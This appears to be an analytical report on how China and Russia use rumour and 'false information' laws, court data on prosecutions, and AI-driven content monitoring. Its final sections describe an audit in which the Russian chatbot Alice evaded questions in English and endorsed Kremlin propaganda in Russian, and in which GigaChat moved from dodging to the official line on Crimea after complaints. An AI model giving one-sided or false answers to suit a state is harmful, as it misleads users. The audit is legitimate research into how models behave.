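The link between rumour and violence is less clear in the English riots of 2024. On 29 July a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Social media users falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and gave him an invented name. The next evening a crowd attacked police outside the town's mosque. The choice of target strongly suggests that the falsehood played a part. But on 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the killer, who came from Cardiff, and the worst rioting in other towns followed over the next few days,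 including attacks on hotels that housed asylum seekers. Either the correction came too late or many rioters would have rioted without the false story. The police inspectorate for England and Wales concluded in 2025 that the causes were complex and that online content had helped the disorder spread.

None of these killings or riots depended on AI. One of the videos behind the Indian rumours was an edited child-safety film from Pakistan, and the Southport falsehood was a few lines of text. AI makes fakes easier to produce and more common, which is a reason to expect more false alarms, but rumours can evidently lead to mob violence without convincing footage.

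Experiments provide strong but limited evidence that chatbots can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in Science, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. The models changed people's views, and the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Lin and colleagues (2025), in Nature, found that a conversation with a chatbot moved voters who opposed a candidate by about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland.

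The researchers assigned people to conversations at random, so the conversations almost certainly caused these changes. It is less clear whether an advertisement or a stray post would have as much effect, since the participants had agreed to sit and talk. The finding is weak evidence of a threat to public order anyway, because a voter who changes sides hasn't disturbed anybody, and accurate arguments persuade people too. A government that treats changed opinions as disorder is no longer addressing the kind of harm that the bridge video caused.

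### Four offences for one rumour

Chinese police and prosecutors can choose among several offences when somebody posts a false story. The wording of the first two offences in this table comes from the legal text that 温州新闻网, a Wenzhou news site, printed with another set of police cases in August 2026.

| Provision | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Article 29 | Deliberately disrupting public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or police incident | 5 to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine |
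| Criminal Law, Article 291-1 | Inventing a report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police incident and spreading it, or knowingly spreading one, with serious disruption of social order | Up to 3 years in prison; 3 to 7 years if the consequences are serious |
| Criminal Law, Article 246 | Defamation in "serious" circumstances | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Criminal Law, Article 293 | "Picking quarrels and provoking trouble", including disturbances in a public place | Usually up to 5 years in prison |

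Article 291-1 is the best drafted of these as a protection against panic. It covers only four kinds of false report, and prosecutors must show that the person knew the report was false and that it seriously disrupted order. It fits the bridge video well but would not cover a false story about a minister's bank account.

Article 29 is much broader, because it adds "rumours" to the four kinds of report without defining the word, and police can apply it without a trial. An official warning reprinted by 温州新闻网 extends responsibility to people who forward a story widely when they knew "or should have known" that it was untrue. People can therefore be held responsible for carelessness, which is hard to avoid for somebody who has just asked a chatbot a question. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June 2026 that police in Sichuan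 had punished a woman for publishing false news that the chatbot Doubao had generated.

Article 293 originally targeted street disorder. In September 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecution office issued an interpretation that treats the internet as a public place, so a post can count as a disturbance. A court spokesman defended the rules as protection for people hurt by rumours, and SHINE quoted him as saying, "No country would consider the slander of other people as freedom of speech". Human Rights Watch objected in *China draconian legal interpretation threatens online freedom* (2013) that police already used the offence of "creating disturbances" against activists, and that the interpretation extended it from actions to words. China Justice Observer lists the interpretation as still valid.

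*Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment* (Li and Hallin, 2024) provides the best evidence of how courts have used it. Li and Hallin read 554 published judgments from September 2013 to the end of 2021 on defamation and on picking quarrels, which they translate as "breach of the peace". Citizens brought 256 of the cases and the state brought the other 298. Of the state's cases, 95 per cent ended in a conviction, compared with 30 per cent of the citizens' cases.

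The study's counts imply that the alleged victim was a specific official or a party or state leader in 212 of the state's 298 cases, or about 71 per cent. In the breach-of-the-peace cases, 79 per cent of the posts concerned the government or officials, often accusing them of corruption or abuse of power. Only two of the 554 cases concerned criticism of a company or a call for a strike.

Courts also treated truth differently in the two kinds of case. When citizens sued, courts examined whether the claim was true, and most acquittals came because it was true or hadn't been proved false. When the state prosecuted somebody for breach of the peace, courts focused mainly on how much public attention the post had attracted and gave less weight to its accuracy. They cited damage to social order in 89 per cent of the convictions.

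Some of these defendants surely lied, and an official falsely accused of taking bribes has a fair complaint. High conviction rates may partly mean that prosecutors pick cases they can win. The sample also ends before chatbots became popular and includes only judgments from a legal database. But it is much larger than any list of "typical cases", and the police didn't choose it. If falsehood were the main concern, courts should have examined truth at least as carefully in the state's cases as in quarrels between neighbours.

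### What a share count measures

Under the best-known rule in the 2013 interpretation, defamation is "serious", and therefore a crime, once the post has had 5,000 clicks or views or 500 forwards, according to the translation in China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2013). This threshold applies only to defamation, though people often describe it as China's general limit for rumours. Article 291-1 has no such number.

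The threshold has a practical justification. Anyone bringing a private prosecution for defamation must show that the circumstances were serious, and a screenshot of the number of clicks or forwards is easier to obtain than proof of mental illness or a ruined career. Li and Hallin found that courts cited clicks or forwards in 70 per cent of the convictions that citizens obtained. A fixed number also limits a judge's discretion, at least in principle.

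A share count is a poor measure of harm, though, because it records how far a post travelled but not what readers did next. Some people forward a story to ask whether it is true, or to mock it. One scholar whom Li and Hallin cite objects that the rule makes a person's guilt depend on what other people do, since the 500th forward turns a private wrong into a crime although the author has done nothing new. An enemy could also use a few hundred fake accounts to push a post to 500 forwards.

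Although 5,000 views would be a lot in a village, the number is also tiny for a national platform, at most one person in 280,000 in a country of 1.4 billion. A message that names a passing stranger as a child kidnapper might get that stranger killed after only 200 people in a local group have read it. A rule based on views would treat a harmless post with 5,000 views nationwide as more serious than that message.

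Reach is better used as one factor among several, as it is in the Rabat test for incitement. Penalising posts for their reach can also suppress accurate news of official wrongdoing, which tends to spread widely. Soon after the interpretation took effect, police in Gansu province detained a 16-year-old who had posted about a suspicious death and accused the local police of mishandling it. They released him within days, after a public outcry. The US congressional commission that monitors China described the case in *Gansu Teenager Detained Under New Rules on Online Rumors*.

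### The reprimand of Li Wenliang

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private chat group of former medical classmates that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS, the disease that had killed hundreds of people in China in 2002 and 2003. He asked them to warn their families without sharing the message, but screenshots of it spread. On 3 January 2020 police summoned Li and had him sign a letter of reprimand, which described his statement as untrue and a serious disturbance of social order.

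Li was wrong that the patients had SARS, though he soon told the group that doctors were still working out which coronavirus it was. The patients had a new disease, later named Covid-19, caused by a closely related virus. But Li was right on the point that mattered to his classmates, that a dangerous infection had reached the hospital and they should protect themselves. On 20 January, 17 days after the reprimand, officials publicly confirmed that the disease spread between people. Li caught it and died on 7 February.

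Nobody can calculate how much harm this one letter caused over those 17 days. Wuhan's health authority had already announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, and other doctors knew what Li knew. The larger effect was probably on those doctors. Wuhan police had announced on 1 January that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and state television repeated the news nationally, which warned any doctor who was thinking of speaking out.

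Chinese institutions later accepted much of this criticism. In late January an article on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued that the public might have been better off believing the rumour, because they would have worn masks and avoided the market. In March the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family.

Article 291-1 requires that a person know the information is false. Ma knew that the bridge was standing, but Li believed what he wrote and had a laboratory report to support it, so the article, properly applied, would not have covered him. But police officers decide quickly whether to issue a reprimand, and in the first days of an emergency they can seldom tell a false alarm from an early warning. It would be sensible for the authorities to act quickly only against people who have plainly invented something, and to answer the others with whatever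 they know.

A case in Shanghai in February 2026 shows that AI makes it harder to separate false rumours from true reports. Police detained a 49-year-old woman surnamed Luo over a video of a collapse at a metro construction site, which state media described as AI-generated. Police announced on a Saturday that the information was fake, but the metro company had told reporters on the Thursday that a collapse had occurred there, in the same area as a leak the day before, according to TRT World's *Chinese police detain woman over fake AI-generated video of Shanghai road collapse*.

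Luo's video may well have shown something that never happened, such as a much larger collapse, but the accident itself was real. Police could have labelled the video as artificial and confirmed the accident in the same notice. TRT World quotes their notice as accusing Luo of "claiming a partial ground collapse", which is roughly what the company had confirmed.

### When the harm is to somebody's image

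The November list is one of several, and others include speech closer to criticism. In July the ministry published 20 cases of rumours about floods and typhoons. According to 温州新闻网's *打击编造传播涉汛涉灾网络谣言，公安部公布20起典型案例* (2026), seven of them involved AI. Most of the others were also plain inventions, such as old flood footage passed off as new.

One woman was punished for writing that a sports field was covered with bodies and that the news didn't dare report it. Another user claimed that a delivery company was ordering all its riders to work through a typhoon regardless of the consequences. If police were right that both stories were invented, correcting them was reasonable. But such stories also anger people about censorship and working conditions, and the notice gives no evidence that these two were false.

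In 17 of the 20 cases, police described the harm in almost the same words, saying that the post misled many users, caused panic among some local users and affected flood relief. They used this description even for a man in Guangdong whose fake video showed an earthquake in Chongqing. The repeated wording is therefore not evidence that any particular post caused these harms.

The 14 cases published in August concern companies, mostly carmakers, and the stated aim is to protect the companies' lawful rights. Only two involved AI-made videos. Police punished one man for saying that nine out of ten accidents involved a certain company's products, which many readers would take as an angry customer's exaggeration. They took criminal measures against another for claiming that a company organised smear campaigns against its competitors and used AI to make its official video of a car drifting. The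 notices hide the brands' names, so outsiders can't check any of these accounts.

In other cases the alleged damage is to the state's own reputation. In June police punished a man who had used AI to put fake officers in advertising videos, partly for undermining the credibility of the police. This case also has an ordinary justification, because fake officers can help swindlers. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the internet regulator penalised accounts the same month for false AI-made military content that had "damaged the military's image". *China tightens control on AI-generated content* (Agarwal) cites a Nikkei Asia report that the official worries behind a recent revision of the cybersecurity law included both fake disaster pictures and harm to the image of senior leaders. Protecting an image, as the chatbot rules do by banning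 harm to the nation's image, is a different aim from preventing panic.

### What automated censorship looks for

Police punish a few hundred people a year for AI-made rumours. Automated systems screen far more speech, but nobody publishes typical examples of their work. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset that partly shows how one such system sorts material. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found the dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The dataset holds 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

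Each item pairs a text with an instruction telling a language model to act as a careful annotator and assign the text to one of 38 categories. The stated purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), based on a small part of the data, reports that the highest-priority categories are military matters, social developments and current political affairs. Social developments include social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. The only explicit example in the whole scheme is Taiwan's political situation, listed under current political affairs.

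The model classifies texts without assessing whether they are true. China Media Project found that it sorted both official announcements and sensational blog posts by subject alone. The material under social developments included a story about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses, and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. A system that can't tell false reports from true ones would be of little use in a campaign against falsehood unless a later stage checked the facts.

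There may be such a stage. The leak shows how texts are labelled, but not whether they are deleted. Nobody has confirmed who built the dataset or whether a regulator ordered it. TechCrunch described it as material for a censorship system, but the instruction mentions only monitoring, and a local government could monitor reports of emergencies to send help.

The history of the monitoring industry makes it less likely that this innocent explanation is complete. China Media Project traces the industry's growth to a scandal in 2007, when parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. The reports were true, and they showed officials how fast public anger could spread online. Within a year, state media, universities and private firms were selling services that warned clients of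 such stories. By 2013, local governments made up 57 per cent of the clients.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes what now happens to posts after the sorting. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI systems that scan text, images, audio and video, and the companies sell these systems or related services to smaller firms. A typical system blocks clear violations, limits the spread of borderline material and passes difficult cases to human reviewers. Some systems give users risk scores that rise with repeated violations. Platforms can also lower a post in search results without telling its author, so the post stays online but few people see it.

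Laws that require companies to police their users have created a market for cheap ways to do it. But Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still look for human reviewers, who must cope with satire, coded language and changing political limits. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is newsworthy. These would be less useful than skill in checking facts if the job were mainly to remove falsehoods.

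The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for this research. Much of the detail comes from companies' marketing, which may exaggerate what the products can do. The same tools also have uncontroversial uses. Baidu's platform looks for pornography and abusive advertising, and the company reports helping police with more than 100 criminal cases, mainly fraud and cybercrime.

### What the published cases can prove

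The police cases seem different from these automated systems. Police identified an invented story and applied a law to one person. The automated systems sort by subject, often act without telling anyone, and may treat true and false reports alike. The misinformation rationale can explain the action against Ma, but not a system that ignores accuracy. Of the two official reasons, only public order could explain both.

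This contrast does not make the bridge case a pretext, since a government can sincerely object to fake disasters while hiding real scandals. But its action against fake disasters is not evidence about whether it hides real scandals, because police choose which cases to publish and have a strong incentive to choose ones that readers will approve of.

Police had many cases to choose from when they picked the ten November cases. IT之家 reports that they handled more than 170 cases of AI-made rumours in the first half of 2026 and punished more than 190 people. By September they had solved more than 11,000 rumour cases of every kind, according to Global Times' *China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (2026). Even if the ten had been drawn at random and none was political, that would be only weak evidence of how many cases overall were political. If a quarter of all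 the cases were political, a random ten would still contain none about one time in 18. Because police picked the ten, they cannot be used to put any limit on the political share.

One case on the list is slight evidence that police enforce the rules evenly, because they punished the person who made up a seizure of rare earths even though the story made the authorities look effective. But the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese opinion-management industry, integrated into the party-state, that includes inauthentic social media activity. Some of the campaigns it examines aimed to drown out news of protests in China and to harass dissidents. As in the Myanmar example, a dislike of falsehood is an unlikely motive for the police campaign if officials pay for such accounts.

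The ministry could settle much of this by releasing all 170 cases with the original posts, or by letting an independent researcher draw a sample. Reviewers should look first for accusations against officials, and then at whether anyone had checked them before the police acted.

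## Russia's ban on false information about its army

Russia's prosecutions for false information about its army are easier to study than the Chinese police cases because a legal scholar has read hundreds of the court decisions and European judges have examined more than 160 complaints. The scholar and the judges found that Russian courts made little effort to check whether statements were true and instead compared them with official accounts, mostly from the Defence Ministry.

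### From fines to prison sentences

In March 2019 Russia introduced fines for spreading "unreliable socially significant information", meaning false statements on matters of public interest. According to Sherstoboeva (2024), in *Russian Bans on ‘Fake News’ about the war in Ukraine*, the authorities must show that a person presented a false statement of fact to the public as true, knowing it was false, and that the statement threatened somebody's life, health or property, or public order.

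In spring 2020, parliament made spreading false information about Covid-19 a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Pavel Chikov, head of the human-rights group Agora, told the exiled news site Meduza that this law treated anything contradicting the state health regulator as fake. He regards it as the model for the army law. Only nine people were charged under the Covid law in two years, according to Meduza's *‘Holding people liable for stating the facts’* (2022).

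On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia's parliament and president both approved laws creating new offences. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code punishes knowingly false information about the armed forces, and separate provisions punish "discrediting" them. This table gives the maximum penalties for an individual. Most of the details come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025).

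| Offence | What it covers | Is a danger or harm required? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Code, Article 13.15(9) | Knowingly false information of public significance | Yes | Fine of 100,000 roubles |
| Administrative Code, Article 20.3.3 | Discrediting the use of the armed forces | No | Fine of 50,000 roubles for the basic offence |
| Criminal Code, Article 280.3 | Discrediting again within a year, or with serious consequences | Not for a repeat | 7 years in prison |
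| Criminal Code, Article 207.3, part 1 | Knowingly false information about the use of the armed forces | No | 5 years in prison |
| Part 2 | The same, for example out of "political hatred" or for money | No | 10 years in prison |
| Part 3 | The same, with "serious consequences" | Yes | 15 years in prison |

The 2019 offence applies only if a statement creates a danger. Parliament left this condition out of the basic offence in Article 207.3, although a conviction can mean prison and not just a fine. It has since raised the maximum prison sentence for that offence from three years to five, and extended the article to cover false information about volunteer units and people and organisations that help the army.

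The misinformation rationale can't justify the ban on discrediting, because an opinion doesn't have to be false to violate it. Courts fined a woman for holding a picture of a white dove with the words "I stand for peace". They also fined a man whose car window displayed only asterisks in place of the letters in the Russian phrase for "No to war".

### The government's reasons

Russian officials cited both misinformation and public order in the first week of the war, when the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta to remove its reports. The regulator said the reports contained false information about an "alleged invasion", which "instils panic among people and creates conditions for mass disorders". Russian courts have also cited national security and territorial integrity. More recently, officials have justified internet controls as protection from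 a "cognitive war" waged by the West, according to *The Great Russian Firewall*, an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research centre.

Some of this would be reasonable in any country at war. Enemies spread false stories, and a false report of a nuclear accident could start a panic. In one of the earliest cases, on the evening of 4 March 2022, a 17-year-old in Novosibirsk reposted a claim, attributed to a Ukrainian official, that pro-Russian Chechen fighters had seized nuclear sites and killed the safety staff. If the claim was false, a government had good reason to correct it quickly.

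But the teenager had added that he hoped the official was lying, so he didn't know whether the claim was true. Investigators still charged him, even though, according to Meduza, he reposted it at 9:22 p.m. Moscow time, more than an hour and a half before the file in which the government published the law was created.

### How courts decide what is false

Sherstoboeva read 446 decisions made between March 2022 and March 2023 under Russia's bans on false information, 36 of them criminal. In about 41 per cent, courts rejected claims that Russian troops had committed crimes or immoral acts in Ukraine, and about 26 per cent concerned the army's casualties, losses or difficulties. Courts often declared photographs and videos of atrocities fake without technical evidence. They called independent casualty figures exaggerated because the Defence Ministry had published lower ones. They also treated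 two true reports as false, one that Russia had sent conscripts to the front and the other that it had offered prisoners release in return for fighting.

The decisions come from a commercial database, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest. But the pattern is consistent and also appears in the most serious cases. When the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza went on trial over a speech in Arizona about the bombing of Ukrainian hospitals and schools, the evidence that he had lied was a document from the army's General Staff stating that "Russia was not at war with Ukraine" and that Russian troops had used no prohibited weapons or methods. He received 25 years in prison, partly for treason.

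Russia's 1991 media law lets journalists repeat official reports without checking them first. There is a case for giving these reports some weight, since a ministry should know where its own troops were. But the wartime courts have turned this protection for journalists into an obligation for everyone to accept official reports and not contradict them.

The sinking of the cruiser Moskva in April 2022 shows how the usual test can fail. The Defence Ministry said a fire had caused ammunition to explode. In January 2026 a Moscow military court convicted a Ukrainian commander of sinking the ship, and the court's press office announced that missiles had destroyed it. The office soon deleted the announcement, but Mediazona's *Battleship in court* (2026) preserves it. Under the usual test, any Russian who said in 2022 that missiles had destroyed the ship was spreading false information.

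This test also changes the meaning of "knowingly". Russian courts presume that defendants knew their statements were false because officials had already given what they considered the correct version on national television. Judges have sometimes asked whether the defendant watched it. The courts therefore treat a person who heard the official denial and honestly disbelieved it as having knowingly lied.

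In the first case that investigators are known to have dropped, a resident of Nizhny Novgorod had posted links to a video from Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops were accused of killing civilians. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia drops criminal charges for spreading fake news about Russian army* (2022) reports that investigators closed the case because the resident posted the links before the Defence Ministry issued its denial. Posting them a few days later could have led to a prison sentence.

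### From a livestream about Bucha to a prison sentence

Russian troops held Bucha for more than a month. After they left, people found many bodies, some with their hands tied, and a Ukrainian regional official said that more than 400 residents had been killed. Russia's Defence Ministry says that Ukraine staged the scene for Western media. Memorial's *Maksim Kruglov is a political prisoner* points out that the UN human rights office has documented the killings.

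In April 2022 Ilya Yashin, a Moscow opposition politician, discussed the killings in Bucha in a YouTube livestream and gave both the Russian and the Ukrainian accounts. Including the Russian account showed that he had heard the denial, though it might also seem a sign of good faith. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which handles serious crimes, accused him of being "reliably aware" that the images from Bucha were a provocation and of acting out of political hatred. The second accusation brought the case under part 2, which carries a minimum prison term of five years.

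At Ilya Yashin's trial, the prosecutor dismissed UN and OSCE reports about Bucha as "biased, one-sided and hostile", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian politician Ilya Yashin sentenced to 8.5 years in prison* (2022). He argued in part that the UN and the EU had ignored earlier violence in Odesa and the Donbas. Even if that were true, it would be little evidence of who killed the people in Bucha. The prosecutor asked for nine years in prison, and in December 2022 the court imposed eight and a half.

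Yashin's lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved his statements false. Meduza's *Cassation court upholds Russian opposition politician Ilya Yashin’s sentence for ‘fakes’* (2023) reports that the judge hearing his last appeal told him to call the war a "special military operation". The court upheld the sentence. A prisoner exchange in August 2024 freed both Yashin and Kara-Murza.

Courts are still punishing people for what they wrote in those weeks. In June 2026, a Moscow court sentenced Maksim Kruglov, a deputy chair of the liberal party Yabloko, to seven years for two posts from April 2022. One gave a UN figure of 1,267 civilian deaths. In the other, quoted in Memorial's *Yabloko deputy chairman Maksim Kruglov sentenced to seven years*, he predicted that the Defence Ministry would call Bucha a provocation and asked for an international investigation. One prosecution witness first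 introduced himself as a political analyst but worked for a state housing-maintenance organisation, according to Meduza's *Moscow court sentences Yabloko opposition party deputy chair to seven years* (2026).

The timing of the case suggests another motive. Authorities opened it in autumn 2025, more than three years after the posts appeared and about a year before parliamentary elections. If they had feared that the posts might cause panic, they would probably have acted sooner. In August 2026 another deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, received 11 years and one month, partly for reposting a British newspaper cover about the war. He argued that he had reposted it before the law took effect. A week before his sentencing, the Supreme Court had barred Yabloko from the elections, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Deputy head of Russia’s anti-war Yabloko party sentenced to 11 years* (2026).

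### How many people Russia has prosecuted

OVD-Info, an independent Russian monitor, had counted 935 criminal cases over anti-war statements by May 2024, including 296 under Article 207.3. It had also counted about ten times as many administrative cases (9,495), which are punished with fines and were mostly for discrediting the army.

A more recent count by the human-rights group Memorial includes cases that don't involve speech. By 18 February 2026, at least 4,029 people in Russia and occupied Ukraine had become defendants in politically motivated cases connected with the war. Courts had issued 2,730 verdicts, none of them acquittals, according to benborges.xyz's *More than 4,000 face war-related political prosecutions in Russia and occupied Ukraine* (2026).

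Prosecutors are also using terrorism law more often, and it covers speech as well as violence. Memorial's *More than 10 convictions a day* reports that 1,234 people were convicted of terrorism offences in the first half of 2026, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Among those who faced only one such charge, 53.8 per cent were convicted of calling for terrorism or justifying it. A fall in false-information cases would therefore not show that the government had become more tolerant.

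### Evidence of harm and milder remedies

Sherstoboeva found that courts always identified a threat of harm, sometimes predicting chaos and social panic, but did so on little evidence. In December 2024 Zakhar Petukhov wrote in a residents' online chat that Russian troops had killed civilians in Bucha. The accusation was by then more than two and a half years old and known around the world. The court found that his message caused readers to feel "anxiety, fear, alarm, and a sense of insecurity", according to Memorial's *Zakhar Petukhov is a political prisoner*, and sentenced him to two years of compulsory labour. News of a massacre ought to alarm people, so their alarm does not show that the news is false or that disorder will follow.

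The government also had milder remedies. It controls national television and can answer a false claim there within hours. It also used a milder penalty for almost identical acts. Aleksandra Skochilenko, an artist in St Petersburg, received seven years in prison for replacing five supermarket price tags with messages against the war, one of which said that the army had bombed an art school sheltering 400 people. Another woman who put similar messages on price tags was only fined for discrediting the army. If a fine was enough in her case, a fear of disorder doesn't justify Skochilenko's prison sentence.

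### Falsehoods that favour the army

The people who complained to the European Court said they knew of no case in which Russia had used Article 207.3 against anyone except real or supposed opponents of the invasion. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have published a systematic search for prosecutions of pro-army falsehoods. OVD-Info's figures can't show whether there were any, because they cover cases about anti-war speech and would omit a prosecution for inventing a Russian victory.

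Russia's prosecution service recorded 187 cases under Article 207.3 in the first year of the war, while Sherstoboeva gives a total of 139 by February 2023, apparently from OVD-Info. The two sources may count differently, and many of the 48 cases missing from the lower total were probably anti-war cases that nobody reported. But a few could concern falsehoods that helped the army, and a researcher would have to read all 187 files to find out.

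Prosecutions for false stories that flatter the army are unlikely because courts treat the Defence Ministry's statements as true. Prosecutors could still charge someone who went beyond the official version, for example by inventing a captured city, but the ministry and anyone who repeats its falsehoods are safe from prosecution.

Supporters of the war have more freedom to criticise the army than its opponents do. According to OSW, pro-war bloggers have described inefficiency, corruption and extreme violence in the military, and the authorities have pressured them but largely tolerated them. OSW says this is because the Kremlin needs their information about the front. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that even supporters of the war have begun to face charges of discrediting the army. These charges make enforcement a little more even between supporters and opponents of the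 war, but they still punish criticism of the army rather than lies in its favour.

### The judgment in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on all the complaints together in February 2025. They came from Novaya Gazeta, the television channel Dozhd and many individuals, about a third of whom had used the words "No to war" or similar words. The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated freedom of expression.

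The judges doubted that the laws were clear enough, and were "not satisfied" that Russia had genuinely pursued the security aims its courts cited. But they assumed the aims were real and asked whether the restrictions were necessary. The Russian courts had not explained how any particular statement threatened security. They had relied only on official denials, without checking the facts or considering whether the speaker acted in good faith. Russia also punished some people for posts made before the laws existed, including photographs of a woman in a Ukrainian embroidered shirt. The judges concluded that the many similar cases were part of "a broader campaign to suppress dissent".

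The Court's hardest case was that of Dmytro Gordon, a Ukrainian journalist who had said of the invading soldiers, "kill them all without mercy". Many governments would punish such words about their own troops. The judges still found a violation because the Russian courts had ignored the fact that Gordon was a Ukrainian speaking about soldiers who were attacking his country. That criticism is fair, but his case is weaker evidence of a pretext than the punishment of peace slogans.

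The judges found that Kara-Murza's arrest and detention had been "a pretext to silence his expression of critical opinions", but they did so under the article on the right to liberty. They decided they had no need to examine Article 18 separately, so they made no formal finding of ulterior purpose. Judge Darian Pavli agreed with the judgment but wrote separately that the Court should have examined Russia's motives more closely, and much earlier. Before Russia was expelled from the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Court belongs, the Court had found Article 18 violations by Russia in only two cases, both brought by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

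Russia took no part in the case, so the judges had to take its reasons from official documents and court decisions. Russia had left the Council of Europe in March 2022 and stopped being bound by the Convention that September. The Court kept its jurisdiction over events before then, but under laws Russia passed in June 2022, its authorities do not carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022.

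Russia had already disobeyed the Court while still bound by the Convention. In March 2022 the judges told Russia not to shut down Novaya Gazeta. That September, days before the Convention stopped applying to Russia, a Moscow court suspended the newspaper's licence on the ground that it had failed to submit a copy of its charter twenty years earlier.

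## Russian chatbots and the new state test of their answers

Two of Russia's main chatbots are Alice, made by the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber. The laws used to imprison people for writing about Bucha could also be used against anyone who runs a chatbot that gives a prohibited answer about it. In 2024 both chatbots avoided questions about territory that Russia had taken from Ukraine, and supporters of the government complained.

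### Complaints about silence

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's human rights council, said at a forum in St Petersburg that he was outraged by two voice assistants, Alice and VKontakte's Marusya. Neither would answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Fadeyev said he had expected propaganda from ChatGPT, but had found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's.

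Igor Ashmanov, a member of the same council, objected instead to telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it a fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. The same month, former president Dmitry Medvedev called Alice a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets.

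Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, told the forum that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now". He said that if the company had answered badly, the authorities would most likely have banned the service. Senior employees rarely say in public that their company blocks too much out of fear. Fadeyev's solution would not have been safe either, since a court sent Ilya Yashin to prison even though he gave both the Russian and the Ukrainian accounts of Bucha.

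GigaChat had a similar problem with Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. On 26 June 2024 Valeria Rytvina, the founder of the Council of Bloggers, complained to the Prosecutor General that GigaChat suggested changing the subject when a user asked which country Crimea belonged to. By the end of June GigaChat was answering that Crimea and Sevastopol had become part of Russia following a referendum, according to Vedomosti's *Генпрокуратуру попросили проверить бот «Мегафона» на соответствие законам* (2024). The new answer didn't mention that the UN General Assembly had declared the referendum invalid. The timing suggests Sber reacted to the complaint, but there is no public evidence that prosecutors ordered the change.

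On 3 July Rytvina complained again, about a bot from the mobile operator MegaFon that passed users' questions to OpenAI's GPT. The bot had said that Crimea and two occupied regions of eastern Ukraine were Ukrainian. MegaFon replied that it only forwarded questions and answers. Lawyers told Vedomosti that the company could face a fine of up to 500,000 roubles, and that its managers might be prosecuted if they had knowingly spread false information.

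The MegaFon complaint at least fits the misinformation rationale in form, since it was about a statement alleged to be untrue. But Rytvina's evidence was the Russian constitution, and Russia's own claims can't settle what other countries recognise. The GigaChat complaint doesn't fit the rationale at all, because a chatbot that changes the subject hasn't spread a falsehood. It is also hard to see how changing the subject could cause a panic.

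An official who sincerely wanted people to be well informed might also object to a chatbot's silence. Fadeyev's remarks fit this more charitable reading fairly well, but Ashmanov's don't, because he objected to giving a child a second account at all. None of these people could give orders to Yandex or Sber, but the companies now had a reason to fear silence as well as a wrong answer. Repeating the official position was the only response nobody had complained about.

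### An audit of seven false narratives

By January 2026 Alice had begun answering questions about the war, at least in Russian. Ihor Samokhodskyi, a Ukrainian policy analyst, tested it and five other chatbots in an EU-funded study, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (2026). He chose seven false or misleading Russian narratives, including claims that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings, hosted secret bioweapon laboratories and is run by Nazis. He asked each chatbot one question about each narrative in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

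This produced 126 answers, and the two experts who rated them largely agreed with each other, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of answers.

| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Refused 6 of 7 | A mixture of refusals and Kremlin narratives | Endorsed Kremlin narratives in 6 of 7, refused none |
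| DeepSeek-V3 | All fully or partly correct | All fully or partly correct | Endorsed Kremlin narratives in 2 of 7 |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Endorsed none | Endorsed none | Endorsed none |

Alice's two headline figures, 86 per cent refusals in English and 86 per cent propaganda in Russian, each represent six answers out of seven. One different answer would move either figure by 14 percentage points. The audit recorded only one answer per question in each language, so it can't show how much Alice's replies vary between attempts. Because Samokhodskyi picked subjects on which Russia is known to spread falsehoods, the figures are also weak evidence of how Alice handles politics in general.

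The difference between languages is better supported than either percentage. If the six refusals had fallen at random among the 14 English and Russian answers, the chance of all six being in English would have been about 1 in 430.

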